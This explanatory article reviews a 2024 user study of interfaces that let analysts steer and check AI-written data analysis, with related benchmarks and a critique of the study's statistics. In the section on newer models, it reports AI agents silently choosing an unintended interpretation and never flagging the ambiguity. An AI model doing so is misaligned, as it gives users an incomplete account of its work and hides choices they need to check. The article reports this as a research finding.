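# The Kazemitabaar et al. (UIST 2024) study of steering and verifying AI data analysis

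## Why an AI's data analysis is hard to steer and check

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people direct and check AI-written data analysis better when the interface splits the work into parts they can edit. The seven authors, two at the University of Toronto and five at Microsoft Research, presented the study, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, that October at UIST, a conference on user interface software. Eighteen experienced analysts each used three programs built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write prose and code on request. Two of the programs, Stepwise and Phasewise, were new designs, and the third, a chat program called Conversational, was the baseline.

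Participants reported significantly more control over the analysis with either new interface than with the chat. They finished nearly all the tasks on every interface, with no significant difference in how long they took or how many hints they needed to find the remaining errors in their work.

The new interfaces are based on earlier observations of 15 analysts, who had trouble correcting ChatGPT and checking its results. These problems start with how an LLM handles a table of data.

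### From question to answer

In these tools, the LLM writes a program to do most of the arithmetic. The user uploads a table and types a question. The software passes the question to the model along with information about the table, such as column names and sample values. The model writes code, usually in Python, and the software runs it on the table and returns the output. The model then writes more code or puts the answer into words. OpenAI's current help page, *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, describes the same process and advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result.

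Code that runs but answers a slightly different question is much harder for the user to catch than code that crashes. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, give the example of an online seller who asks how many items bought in November were returned. The seller is looking for quality problems and wants the number of distinct products, which is two. The AI adds up the returned units and answers five. Both are sensible readings of "items", and the prompt doesn't mention the seller's purpose. The code also does exactly what the AI's explanation describes.

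Ordinary questions about data are full of such gaps. In *ConDABench*, a benchmark built from published data articles, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) discuss a question about how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets. Neither the question nor the source passage defines "low-budget". A threshold of a million dollars reproduces the published correlation, and other thresholds give other numbers. An assistant can ask the user which threshold to use, pick one and state it, or pick one silently.

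The table adds further gaps, because somebody has to decide how to handle blank cells and impossible values. With code execution, o4-mini answered every question correctly on the clean tables that Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prepared for *RADAR*, but its performance fell by 59% when they added flaws such as missing entries and end times earlier than start times. Sometimes the information needed to interpret a doubtful column is not in the table. More than 57% of the government datasets that Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) collected for *Data Analysis in the Wild* came with separate explanatory material, such as data dictionaries.

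Newer models still have this problem. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) took 51 prediction tasks, gave the column to be predicted a neutral name, added a plausible second column and reworded the prompt to fit either. Five AI agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the unintended column on 39 to 63% of the tasks. Choosing at random would give a similar rate, so the more important finding is that the agents did not flag the ambiguity in any of those cases. They handed in a working model and a well-formed file, with no sign that they had made a choice.

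### Steering and verification

Kazemitabaar and colleagues divide the user's work into *steering* and *verification*. Steering means moving the AI's output from its first state to the result the user wants. Verification means understanding the output, checking that it is right and rests on no wrong assumption, and deciding whether to refine it.

Steering and checking depend on each other, since a user who has not noticed the wrong count of returned items has no reason to steer. But after an error is noticed, someone still has to decide whether to correct the bad value or drop the row. LLMs can also have trouble after errors are pointed out, though this may not carry over to people. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, gave three LLMs tables in which human reviewers had marked every faulty cell that mattered to the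 question. The marks changed accuracy only slightly, and the change was statistically uncertain. When the models could run code, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on tables the reviewers had repaired than on the marked ones.

### The formative study

Before designing anything, Kazemitabaar and colleagues watched 15 people (12 men and 3 women) analyse data with ChatGPT. A formative study of this kind is meant to find out what a design should address. All 15 came from the authors' own research institute and regularly analysed data with Python in computational notebooks, documents that interleave blocks of code with their output. Each had a session of about an hour, thought aloud throughout, and worked on one of four tasks:

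- cleaning inconsistent columns in a dataset on food choices (three people)
- merging five datasets on national happiness and plotting the countries that changed most between 2015 and 2019 (four people)
- finding patterns of price and availability in New York Airbnb listings (four people)
- training an explainable model to predict heart disease and reporting the main factors (four people)

They used the Noteable plugin, an add-on that let ChatGPT write code into an online notebook, where Noteable ran it. ChatGPT then displayed and interpreted the output. At the time, the plugin was the only public tool comparable to ChatGPT's own data analysis feature. OpenAI closed plugins to new conversations on March 19, 2024 and to existing ones on April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on its community forum. The Noteable team moved to the software company Confluent.

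The participants wrote 301 prompts, which the authors sorted by purpose.

| Purpose of the prompt | Prompts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 106 | 35% | "exclude the ones that are purely categorical" |
| Exploring the data | 76 | 25% | "which country names are inconsistent" |
| Helping with verification | 57 | 19% | whether the USA, absent from the heat maps, was also absent from the files |
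| Asking for an explanation | 21 | 7% | how the code had computed something |

Other prompts simply set the AI a task or asked it to suggest a method, and for these the authors give no counts.

Of the steering prompts, 34 asked the AI to clean or reshape particular columns, and 20 asked it to change code from earlier steps. Another 36, about a third of the total, corrected an assumption that the AI had made without checking with the user. For instance, one participant wanted code that could assign each row to several classes, but the AI wrote code that picked only the closest one.

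The figure for verification understates how much participants checked, because they most often did so by reading the code and looking at the output, which leaves no prompt to count. Replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and the longest ran to 152 lines and 717 words. Conversations averaged 20 AI messages, so a participant had roughly 480 lines of code and 2,700 words to read in an hour.

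Participants lost track of this history and the assumptions that had accumulated in it. They asked for an undo button. Without one, they told ChatGPT to "undo the last step" or to ignore the earlier cleaning and start from scratch. Each of these requests added another prompt and another reply to read and check.

These counts come from one institute and one tool. The study also reports no score for the finished analyses, so it shows where the effort went but not how many wrong assumptions went unnoticed.

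### What checking looks like up close

Gu and colleagues studied verification by itself in a study presented at the CHI conference in 2024. They showed 22 professionals with data analysis experience at a large software company analyses already produced by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, the earlier name of ChatGPT's data analysis feature. Most of the analyses contained an error. In the study's scenario, an intern had written the prompt and was unsure of the answer, and the participants had to judge it. They could read the AI's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original, intermediate and result tables. They could not send follow-up prompts, so their skill at writing prompts could not affect the results.

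Kazemitabaar et al. distinguish checking the procedure (what the AI did) from checking the data (whether the values make sense). They recorded 52 episodes of verification, each running from the first look to a verdict, and in 41 of them the participant began with the procedure. Participants often changed their approach when they suspected a problem. On 31 occasions, a participant had noticed an issue but not yet confirmed an error. They checked the data next on 17 of these occasions, and on 13 of those 17 they had switched from checking the procedure. One participant, checking a list of the top-rated Nivea products, suspected that the AI had left out the "Nivea Men" brand, so they filtered the original table for that brand and spot-checked products.

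Reading the AI's procedure could also mislead participants. On the returned-items question, one participant looked through the original data using the AI's explanation and code as a guide, used them to predict the result, and accepted the wrong answer because it matched. The participant was judging the AI's answer by the AI's own interpretation of the question. A chat that shows only an explanation, some code and a result makes this mistake easy, because users have little else to compare the answer against.

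### Three design goals

From their own observations and from earlier research, Kazemitabaar and colleagues drew three goals for a better interface.

Participants had tried to work out the AI's assumptions from its code and correct them with follow-up prompts, including the 36 corrections. Kazemitabaar and colleagues therefore proposed showing each assumption separately from the code that acts on it and letting the user edit it directly. Gu and colleagues had also observed that their participants often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions. In a task on hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it was assuming a column named "2021" held the rank for that year, and two participants caught the misreading from that statement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in other ways and the researchers did not deliberately vary the stated assumptions.

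Later work with AI agents gives stronger reasons to show users such choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had LLMs test the same hypothesis on the same data thousands of times. Conclusions differed even among runs that passed an audit for valid method, and the researchers traced the differences to identifiable choices, such as which variables to control for. In a pilot with 150 agents on stock-market data, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that a single choice could account for nearly all the variation between agents, and that agents who made the same choice differed little in how they carried it out. If a few decisions explain most of the variation, a person could reasonably review them one by one. However, an editable list contains only what the model writes into it, and the agents in *Ambig-DS* gave no sign of the one ambiguity that mattered.

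In response to the problems of long replies and lost history, Kazemitabaar et al. proposed that the system stop at intervention points, where the user can check and change a limited amount of work. A correction should then update only the part it concerns, instead of adding another reply at the bottom of a chat. They also drew on *Conversational Challenges in AI-Powered Data Science* (Chopra, Singha and colleagues, 2023), which observed 14 data scientists and surveyed 114. ChatGPT could not run code in that study, so people copied data descriptions in and code out by hand. They spent 64% of their time preparing prompts and 27% adapting the code, which left about 9% for validating it. The literature review in *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026) shows that getting lost in long analytical conversations was still an open research problem two years after the Noteable sessions. However, neither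 the formative study nor Chopra and colleagues compared long replies with short ones, so the benefit of dividing the work into smaller pieces was a conjecture at this stage.

About half of the prompts (154 of 301) were for exploring, verifying or asking for explanations. These questions were useful, but they often pulled the main conversation away from the task. Kazemitabaar et al. proposed a separate place for them, where a user could look into the data or test an assumption without adding to the main line of work.

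The goals conflict to some extent. Each added intervention point reduces how much the user must take in at each stop, but it also adds an interruption before any result appears. Kazemitabaar et al. built two systems instead of trying to settle this tradeoff in advance. Stepwise works through one subgoal at a time, and Phasewise lays out the whole task in three editable phases.

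## How users steer and check an analysis in the three interfaces

One of the study's six tasks illustrates how the interfaces differ. Participants received a table of data science salaries and had to find the ten positions with the highest mean salary for remote work at US-based companies. Without user guidance, the AI failed to clean the country codes and failed to use the column that records how much of a job is remote.

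*Get a full dataset of global AI, ML, Data salaries*, the download page for a public salary survey with matching columns, describes the company's location as a standard country code. The remote column holds 0 for little or no remote work, 50 for partly remote and 100 for fully remote, so an analyst who remembers that column still has to decide whether 50 counts as remote.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues made the formatting of their datasets less consistent so that the AI would fail. The three rows below, including the code "US-CA", are an invented example of inconsistent formatting. All three are for the same job title.

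| Company location | Place of work | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| US | remote | $120,000 |
| US-CA | remote | $180,000 |
| US | on site | $90,000 |

The mean salary for this job depends on which mistakes the user repairs:

| Repairs | Rows included | Mean salary |
|---|---|---|
| None | first and third | $105,000 |
| Country only | all three | $130,000 |
| Remote work only | first | $120,000 |
| Both | first and second | $150,000 |

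Any of the four means would look reasonable in a table of salaries.

### How the interfaces produce their parts

All three interfaces use OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model bases its first assumptions on the user's question and a summary of the table that includes sample values from every column. If the sample values don't include "US-CA", nothing in the model's input shows that the column is inconsistent.

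The prompt gives the model a fixed format to fill in. In Phasewise, the model names the columns it considers relevant and lists assumptions under each one. It pairs every assumption with an action, and each half should be four to seven words long. For the salary question, a pair might read "US companies have code 'US' - keep rows where code equals 'US'". The prompt contains no sample answers because Kazemitabaar and colleagues expected the model to stick too closely to them. The interface highlights column names and other keywords in each pair as small editable fields, so a user can change one word without rewriting the sentence.

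In Stepwise and Phasewise, each list of assumptions, each plan and each block of code is a separate component in a tree. To generate a new component, the software gives the model only the contents of the components on the path from the root to that point.

An edit stays pending until the user submits it, and the user can reverse it with an undo button. After submission, the system generates the next component or regenerates the ones below. It also keeps the unedited version as a branch, which the user can reopen from a tab at the top of the screen. Editing the most recent component does not create a branch, which limits the number of tabs.

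### Finding the two errors

Conversational lists its assumptions and actions as bullet points, then immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. The user can read the bullets and the code but cannot edit either. A careful user could spot the country error in the line of code that keeps only "US" rows. The remote error is harder to spot because the user has to notice that a line is missing. To fix either error, the user changes the original prompt or writes a follow-up, such as a request to include "US-CA" and keep only remote jobs. Participant P10 found this so awkward that they copied a line of code into the follow-up prompt, edited it there and asked the AI to put it back.

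Stepwise first loads the data and then proposes one subgoal at a time. For the salary question, a subgoal might be to select the US companies. Its assumptions and actions appear before any code, and the user can edit, add, remove or reorder them. For example, the user could replace the exact match with a looser one. Once the code has run, the user can open the filtered table and check that it includes the "US-CA" row. The table would also include the on-site job, but the user cannot yet tell whether the AI has omitted the remote condition or will apply it in the next subgoal. They can add the condition immediately or wait. Even after the AI marks the task complete, the user can add another assumption and continue.

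Phasewise handles the whole task in three phases. The first shows the columns that the model selected, with its assumptions about each column and about the final output. The user can open statistics for a column, including a table of how often sample values occur, which might list "US" and "US-CA" separately. If the remote column is absent, the user can add it before the AI writes any code. The second phase is a plan in plain language, with steps the user can edit and optional steps the user can tick. The third phase is the code and its output. Of the three interfaces, Phasewise gives the user the earliest chance to catch the remote error, but the user still has to notice that the column is missing from the list.

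Users of both new interfaces can also repair the code itself. On the salary task, participant P9 selected the line that tested whether the company location was equal to "US" and asked the AI to "look for containing 'US' instead of strict equality". In the invented example, this change alone raises the mean from $105,000 to $130,000. The same change would not be right for every table, since it would miss "United States" and include "AUS", the code for Australia.

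### Tools for checking

All 18 participants checked results by inspecting variables, which are the tables and values that the code creates as it runs. They did this to compare one turn with the next and to see whether an operation had worked. All three interfaces let users inspect variables and had a text filter for finding particular values. Stepwise and Phasewise also had a side panel with three tools.

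| Tool | Purpose | Uses | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side query | Asking a question about the data, which the AI answers by writing and running code | 82 | 18 |
| Ask Question | Getting an explanation of selected code | 26 | 13 |
| Generate Code | Getting new or changed code for a selected passage | 17 | 10 |

Participants used 62 of the 82 side queries to understand the data and its limits, and 14 to request a plot to inspect. P9 plotted a column's distribution to choose a better threshold for outliers. Others used the answers to write new assumptions and add them to the list. On the salary task, a user could discover "US-CA" by asking for every distinct country code. The chat had no side-query panel, so P4 and P10 asked these questions in the main conversation. P10 liked being able to make side queries without interrupting the history they had built up.

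Ask Question was most useful when the AI used functions that participants did not know. P2, for example, asked about *fillna* and discovered that the code was replacing missing values with "Unknown", which P2 did not want. P12 used the tool to ask why a piece of code produced an error.

These features did not replace reading the code. P12 remarked that "you still have to read all the code", and P8 thought that the user had to know how to program. What users could check by inspecting variables also depended on how the AI had written the code. Sometimes the code overwrote a table at each stage, leaving only the last version, or went straight to the final result. In the salary task, such code would show the ten means but not the rows behind them, so users would find it hard to question the $130,000 figure. P3 said of one such case, "I guess I would need to trust in this case."

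Some participants steered the AI towards code they could check, although their requests did not correct any errors. P16 added a step to the plan so that the output would include other relevant columns as well as the final answer. P4 added a step that displayed a few groups for manual checking. P6 asked for a solution that was easier to understand.

### What participants liked and disliked

#### Small steps

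Many participants liked working through the analysis in pieces. P15 could concentrate on each step, P9 thought of unusual cases along the way, and P11 found it easier to locate a problem. P10 was less afraid to edit the AI's work when it was "just a couple of lines", but felt that using Phasewise was like debugging someone else's code.

Four participants (P4, P5, P13 and P18) disliked not knowing what would come next. P18 did not want the AI to do everything at once, but added, "I want to know what it's gonna do next". P5 felt less confident without seeing the steps in advance. P6 had trouble finding the right step to edit, and found that Phasewise's fuller structure helped their memory.

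Participant P7 felt less need to validate the answer at the end because they had inspected each step. This is reasonable if any error would be within a step, but a step could also be missing. In the salary task, the AI could correctly select the US companies, calculate the means and sort them, and the answer would still be wrong if no step removed the on-site jobs.

#### Column overviews

Seven participants liked how Phasewise grouped statistics and assumptions under each column. P6 could see how the AI would treat every column, and P9 said users would often end up asking for this information anyway. In a task about Korean dramas, P3 saw in the statistics that some genres had the value "Unknown" and immediately changed the assumptions to handle them, before the AI wrote the code.

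The same screen overwhelmed others. P16 was "frustrated by the amount of things" on it, and P8 expected it to become cumbersome with a large dataset. P4 found some of the assumptions irrelevant to the task and wanted the system to choose what to show based on context. A more selective display would be easier to read, but the AI would choose what to leave out, and in the salary task it had already left out the relevant column.

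#### Structured edits and free prompts

Participants who edited an assumption did not have to describe the change in a prompt. P5 described this as "less talking and more clicking on buttons". P12 said that small changes in the chat took a lot of tweaking. For minor corrections, participants generally preferred to edit the code by hand, and many were frustrated that the chat did not allow it. But P3 sometimes asked the AI to make an edit so that it would fit the rest of the code, and P10 did not like changing code that someone else had written.

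Five participants (P4, P5, P6, P8 and P11) sometimes preferred the chat. P4 did not understand how changes to the assumptions in Phasewise affected the output, but said of the chat, "I know exactly how writing a prompt is going to affect it". P8 found plain language easier and faster, and felt that editing in Stepwise was like "trying to change the syntax of the AI". P5 wanted to write deliberately vague prompts to see how much the AI would understand.

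P11 worried about presenting structured input neatly, whereas in the chat they could let the AI work things out. But P11 also looked at assumptions more critically when they could edit them. When the chat displayed fixed assumptions, P11 would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". At least for P11, then, the chat was comfortable partly because it called for less scrutiny.

#### Checking early or seeing a result first

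In Stepwise and Phasewise, users review assumptions before they see any result. Participants often wanted the opposite order. P6 preferred to "see the result first and then trim it", and P18 wanted to go back only if the result was nonsense. P4 complained about how long the steps took before a result appeared, and said that a small working memory made it easier to judge a complete output.

P10 and P14 found that the assumptions or the plan lacked enough detail about how the AI would handle or calculate something. The seven-word format is partly responsible because it leaves little room to describe a method. P8 expected errors in the code even when the plan looked reasonable, so approving the plan gave little assurance that the code would be correct. A user in that position can generate the code to find out what the plan means.

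### When edits did not carry through

The system generated components from top to bottom, so when participants went back and changed an earlier component, it regenerated the later ones and discarded any edits they had made there. P8 discovered this only after losing an edit. P18 avoided changing the beginning of a problem in Stepwise, though it seemed the natural place to make the change, because "everything underneath it will drop".

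The salary question shows how this could undo a correct repair. Suppose a Phasewise user fixes the country match in the code, as P9 did, and gets a mean of $130,000. The user then notices the remote error, returns to the first phase and adds the remote column. The system writes a new plan and new code. If the new code again looks for an exact match with "US", the mean becomes $120,000. The earlier version is still in its own branch, but neither branch contains both repairs, so neither gives the right answer.

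Changes did not update the components above them either, so after the user edits the code, the assumption above it still describes the old match. P18 accepted such mismatches, having "taken over from the AI" by that point, but suggested that the system highlight the parts that a change had made invalid and leave them in place. Others wanted the components to stay consistent in both directions. P10 worried about having to "read everything every time" they made a small change, but P5 liked how changes spread from one component to the next.

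Later work suggests that a system can avoid at least some of this regeneration. In *CohortFlow*, Chen, Serapio and colleagues (2026) built an agent for selecting groups of patients that changes only the corrected requirement and keeps any work that does not depend on it. It matched the intended requirements about as well as a version that restarted after each correction (77.0% against 76.4%, not a significant difference), and it handled corrections to finished requests with 64.8% less delay.

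A different failure occurred when a participant edited an assumption and the model generated code that did not reflect the edit. Kazemitabaar and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of generative AI that an interface can make worse. The model can easily miss a small change to one assumption in a long prompt with many instructions. Displaying each assumption in its own box also encourages users to expect the model to follow it. A user who changes "equals 'US'" to "contains 'US'" still has to check the code or the filtered table to see whether the change had any effect.

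### Three design questions

Kazemitabaar and colleagues used these experiences to derive three questions for designers of such tools: when users should be able to steer, what help they need in deciding how to steer, and what means they should use to steer.

Kazemitabaar et al. suggest letting users switch between structured edits and free-form prompts, and showing them how each edit changes what the model receives. Seeing that change would help someone like P4, who could not predict the effect of editing an assumption. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), He, Kim and colleagues studied a tool for planning the work of several AI agents, in which users could give written feedback on all or part of a plan or edit it directly. The 13 participants combined these methods, which supports offering both feedback and direct editing.

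To help users check assumptions, a future tool could look for evidence relevant to each one. For the salary data, it might list the country codes beside the assumption that they are uniform. Kazemitabaar and colleagues warn that irrelevant information can reduce trust and overload the user, and that people may come to depend on the AI's guidance and stop checking for themselves.

The hardest question to settle is when users should step in. Frequent stops gave participants more confidence, but they also delayed the result, took more effort and could push users into decisions before they knew the consequences, which design researchers call premature commitment. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdaLens* that editing the steps beforehand is not enough for long-running analyses, because the agent keeps choosing new directions as it works. Their system lets analysts pause, change or stop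 a line of analysis while it is running.

For shorter tasks, Kazemitabaar and colleagues propose that the AI first attempt the whole task without interruption, then offer many detailed points where the user can check and steer the analysis. This resembles the information visualisation rule of giving an overview first and details on demand. It would suit participants such as P6 and P18, who wanted a result to react to, but none of the three interfaces in the study worked this way. For the salary question, the user would first see ten positions and their mean salaries, and could then open the columns, assumptions and steps behind them. The first table would not show either error, so the user would still need a reason to open the details.

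## How well users found and fixed the AI's errors

Kazemitabaar and colleagues recruited 18 analysts (10 men and 8 women) from a large research university for their main experiment. All were proficient in Python, 13 had at least three years of data analysis experience, and 14 used LLMs for coding weekly or daily.

Each participant did two tasks on each of the three interfaces, for 36 attempts per interface and 108 in total. Because everyone used all three, a few unusually skilled people could not make one interface look better. Kazemitabaar and colleagues varied the order of the interfaces to balance out the effects of practice and tiredness, but kept the tasks in the same order for everyone.

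### Six tasks with two errors each

The tasks came from ARCADE, a benchmark of 1,082 data analysis problems described in *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022). Yin and colleagues hired freelance data scientists to write the questions as they would put them to an AI assistant. In a small sample that Yin and colleagues examined, about 45% of the questions were underspecified, mostly because they left open the form of the answer, such as which columns to show.

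Kazemitabaar et al. wanted the AI to misread the data, so in the anime table, for example, they capitalised only the first theme or tag in each list. Code that treats "Comedy" and "comedy" as different words then miscounts them. Each task had two known errors.

| Task | Question | What the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five highly rated Nivea products | Missed Nivea's sub-brands; did not extract the numbers from the rating column |
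| 2 | Most common tag for each anime theme | Did not split lists of themes correctly; overlooked inconsistent capitals |
| 3 | Twenty most popular Korean dramas with a single genre | Kept dramas whose genre was "Unknown"; ignored extreme outliers in the votes |
| 4 | Ten best-paid positions for remote work at US companies | Did not clean the country codes; ignored the remote-work column |
| 5 | Five Bollywood films with the highest percentage return | Did not clean the budgets correctly; did not calculate missing revenues from the Indian and worldwide figures |
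| 6 | Three lowest-scoring Euroleague basketball matches | Chose the wrong columns for the scores; did not combine scores by game and round |

Before the experiment, they ran each task ten times on each interface with no user intervention, and the AI failed every time.

Participants had a ten-minute tutorial and a five-minute warm-up on each interface. The lead author ran all the sessions and explained each dataset and its relevant columns before the task. Participants knew their job was to find and correct the AI's mistakes. They thought aloud and told the experimenter when they believed the answer was right. If an error remained, the experimenter gave a hint about it, up to two per task. A task counted as completed if the participant fixed both errors within 15 minutes, with or without hints.

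These conditions probably made errors easier to find than they would be at work. In the salary task, someone who has just heard which columns matter is more likely to notice that the AI ignored one. After a few tasks, participants could also have guessed that the AI's first answer was always wrong. Because no first answer was correct, the experiment could not measure how long people would take to check correct answers or how often they would wrongly change them.

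### Completion and hints

| | Conversational | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Not completed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints on completed tasks | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Hints plus non-completions | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean time on completed tasks | 543 s | 658 s | 588 s |

Participants completed 101 of the 108 tasks. The seven failures were too few for a statistical comparison, and three of them came from one person, P13. The completion rate is weak evidence of how well participants would have done unaided, because the experimenter pointed out errors they had missed.

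On 31 occasions, a participant declared a task finished while an error remained, and the experimenter gave a hint. Without the experimenter's check, the participant would have handed in a wrong result. If each hint dealt with one error, participants fixed 171 of the 202 errors in the completed tasks (85%) without help.

Participants needed 13 hints with Conversational, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared these counts with a Friedman test, which ranks each person's results on the three interfaces and checks whether the rankings are similar across people. The differences were not significant (p = .606). If the interfaces made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 61% of the time. The paper reports the test statistic as F(2,34) = 1.0, but the p-value fits a chi-square statistic, which is usual for this test. An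 F of 1.0 would give a p-value of about .38, which is also not significant.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues recorded hints only for completed tasks, so the hint counts also make an interface look better when people failed to finish tasks on it. Adding the unfinished tasks to the hints gives 14 problems for Conversational and 12 each for Stepwise and Phasewise. Stepwise's lead over Conversational falls from five to two, and its lead over Phasewise disappears.

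### How large a difference could the study have missed?

The hint counts don't establish whether participants missed fewer errors with Stepwise than with Conversational. If each hint belonged to a separate attempt, participants needed help in 36% of attempts with Conversational and 22% with Stepwise. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that gap of 14 percentage points runs from about -7 to +35, so Stepwise users might miss slightly more errors than Conversational users, or hardly any. With the non-completions included, the gap is 6 points and the interval runs from about -17 to +28.

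An experiment would need about 165 attempts per interface, or about 83 participants at two tasks each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 14 points. These figures are rough because the calculation treats every attempt as independent, although attempts by the same person or on the same task are likely to be related.

General advice on sample sizes gives numbers of the same order. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, uses d = .4 as a typical effect in psychology, where d is the difference between two means in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time takes 52 people if each tries two conditions, and at least 75 if there are three conditions to compare in pairs. Showing that a difference is negligible takes more people, and Brysbaert's figure is 215 for a test that the effect lies between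 -.2 and .2.

Brysbaert also warns against reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Kazemitabaar and colleagues come close to doing this when they summarise their results as "no difference in task success, completion time, or number of required verification hints". They found no significant difference, but their data don't rule out one large enough to matter.

Participants took about nine minutes per completed task with Conversational, just under ten with Stepwise and eleven with Phasewise. An analysis of variance, which tests for differences among several means, found no significant difference, but the mean time with Phasewise was 21% longer than with Conversational. If the paper's standard deviations describe individual completed tasks, a rough interval for that difference, corrected for three comparisons, runs from Phasewise being about 20 seconds faster to about four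 minutes slower.

Kazemitabaar et al. treat the times as only indicative, because thinking aloud slows people down. The means also omit tasks that participants failed to complete. Counting each of those tasks as taking the full 15 minutes would raise the means to 553 seconds for Conversational, 623 for Stepwise and 671 for Phasewise, so the times don't suggest that the new interfaces save time.

### Ratings of control, correction and checking

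After using each interface, participants answered eight questions on rating scales. Where a Friedman test showed a difference among the three interfaces, Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared them in pairs with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each person's change in rating. Because there were three pairs, they divided the usual significance threshold of .05 by three and wrote the result as .016.

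| Rating | Stepwise against Conversational | Phasewise against Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| In control of the analysis | higher, p = .001, d = .42 | higher, p = .004, d = .42 |
| Easy to intervene and fix the AI | higher, p = .011, d = 1.05 | higher, p = .012, d = .55 |
| Easy to verify the AI's responses | higher, p = .016, d = 1.44 | higher, p = .016, d = .47 |
| Overwhelmed by information and options | no significant difference | higher, p = .008, d = .11 |

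Participants did not find it significantly easier with the new interfaces to steer the AI towards the solution they wanted or to solve the tasks, and they did not feel significantly more successful. The steering result is surprising, since fixing the AI's mistakes is a large part of steering. Perhaps the new interfaces made it easier to step in but did not make the effect of an edit easier to predict. Some participants complained that their edits were lost or ignored, which would fit that explanation.

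The evidence is strongest for users' sense of control. Both verification results are barely significant, with p-values of .016 against a threshold of .0167. The study had 18 participants, so a slightly different answer from one or two of them could have made either result nonsignificant.

The correction also covers only the three pairs within each question. Correcting for all 24 comparisons across the eight questions would lower the threshold to about .002, and only the result for control with Stepwise would pass. That standard is harsh for questions that overlap so much, and all six comparisons on control, fixing and verification favour the new interfaces. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could still plausibly explain the verification results.

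#### Why the effect sizes are hard to interpret

The smallest p-value in the table (.001) comes with a smaller effect (d = .42) than a p-value of .011 does (d = 1.05). One would expect the opposite, since every comparison involves the same people.

Part of the explanation may be that researchers calculate d in two ways when each person gives two ratings. They can divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the individual differences (dz), or by the average standard deviation of the two sets of ratings (dav). Brysbaert gives the relation between them, where r is the correlation between people's two ratings:

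dz = dav / √(2(1 − r))

If almost everyone rates one interface slightly higher than the other, dav is small but dz is large, so the p-value is low. Kazemitabaar and colleagues do not specify which version of d they report, although the statistical primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* stresses that researchers should.

The formula can also be used to check the reported numbers, but only approximately, because it applies to a t-test rather than the Wilcoxon test. For control with Stepwise, a p-value of .001 from 18 people corresponds to a dz of about .93. A dav of .42 is consistent with that if the two sets of ratings correlate at about .9, which is high but possible.

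The reported effect size of 1.44 for verification with Stepwise does not fit its p-value of .016. That p-value corresponds to a dz of about .63, so dav could not exceed 1.26 even if the correlation between paired scores were -1, the lowest possible. The study's preprint, posted on 2 July 2024, gives .44, which would fit a correlation of about .76, so 1.44 may be a misprint. The d of .11 for feeling overwhelmed is also doubtful, because it would require a correlation of about .99.

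In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) trace many methodological problems in quantitative research at the CHI conference to statistical reporting, especially of effect sizes. Brysbaert writes that significant effects in small studies tend to overestimate the true effect. The ratings in this experiment are therefore better evidence that participants felt more control than of the size of the difference.

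### What else the chat lacked

Unlike the chat, the new interfaces broke the task into editable parts, but they also added the code editor and the side panel. A chat with that editor and panel might have given participants much of the same feeling of control.

Stepwise and Phasewise share these tools but divide the task differently. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report no significant difference between the two on any rating. The shared tools may have produced most of the gain, or both ways of dividing the task may have helped about equally. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding the editor and side panel to the chat, leaving the editable assumptions and the stops for review as the main differences between it and the other two systems.

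Kazemitabaar et al. modelled the simpler baseline on ChatGPT's data analysis feature, so the ratings compare their complete designs with the kind of tool analysts were already using. The ratings cannot show which part of the designs made the difference.

### Prepared questions and unfamiliar interfaces

Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that the altered data and the ready-made questions made the tasks less realistic. In ordinary work, users write their own first prompt, and a careful analyst might mention remote work or inconsistent country codes from the start. Participants couldn't do this because they were all given the same question. Using the same question also meant that they all faced the same errors, which made the interfaces easier to compare, and it kept them from copying different amounts of the task description into their prompts. This was a sensible choice for studying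 how people repair an analysis, but it doesn't show which errors a better first prompt would have prevented.

Participants used each interface for only about 30 minutes after the tutorial. With more practice, they might have learned which edits carried through and found Phasewise less overwhelming. They might also have grown tired of approving assumptions and stopped reading them. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest following users for longer, for example with diary studies.

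Kazemitabaar and colleagues also mention two biases that could affect the ratings. People may favour something because it is new or because they think the researcher wants them to like it. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!"*, measured the second bias in 450 interviews in Bangalore, India. Respondents were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. To reduce this bias, the experimenter in the interface study claimed no connection with the prototypes and asked participants about specific experiences. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also checked what participants said against screen recordings and usage logs. Participants may still have guessed which interfaces were the researchers' own, since one of the three closely resembled ChatGPT.

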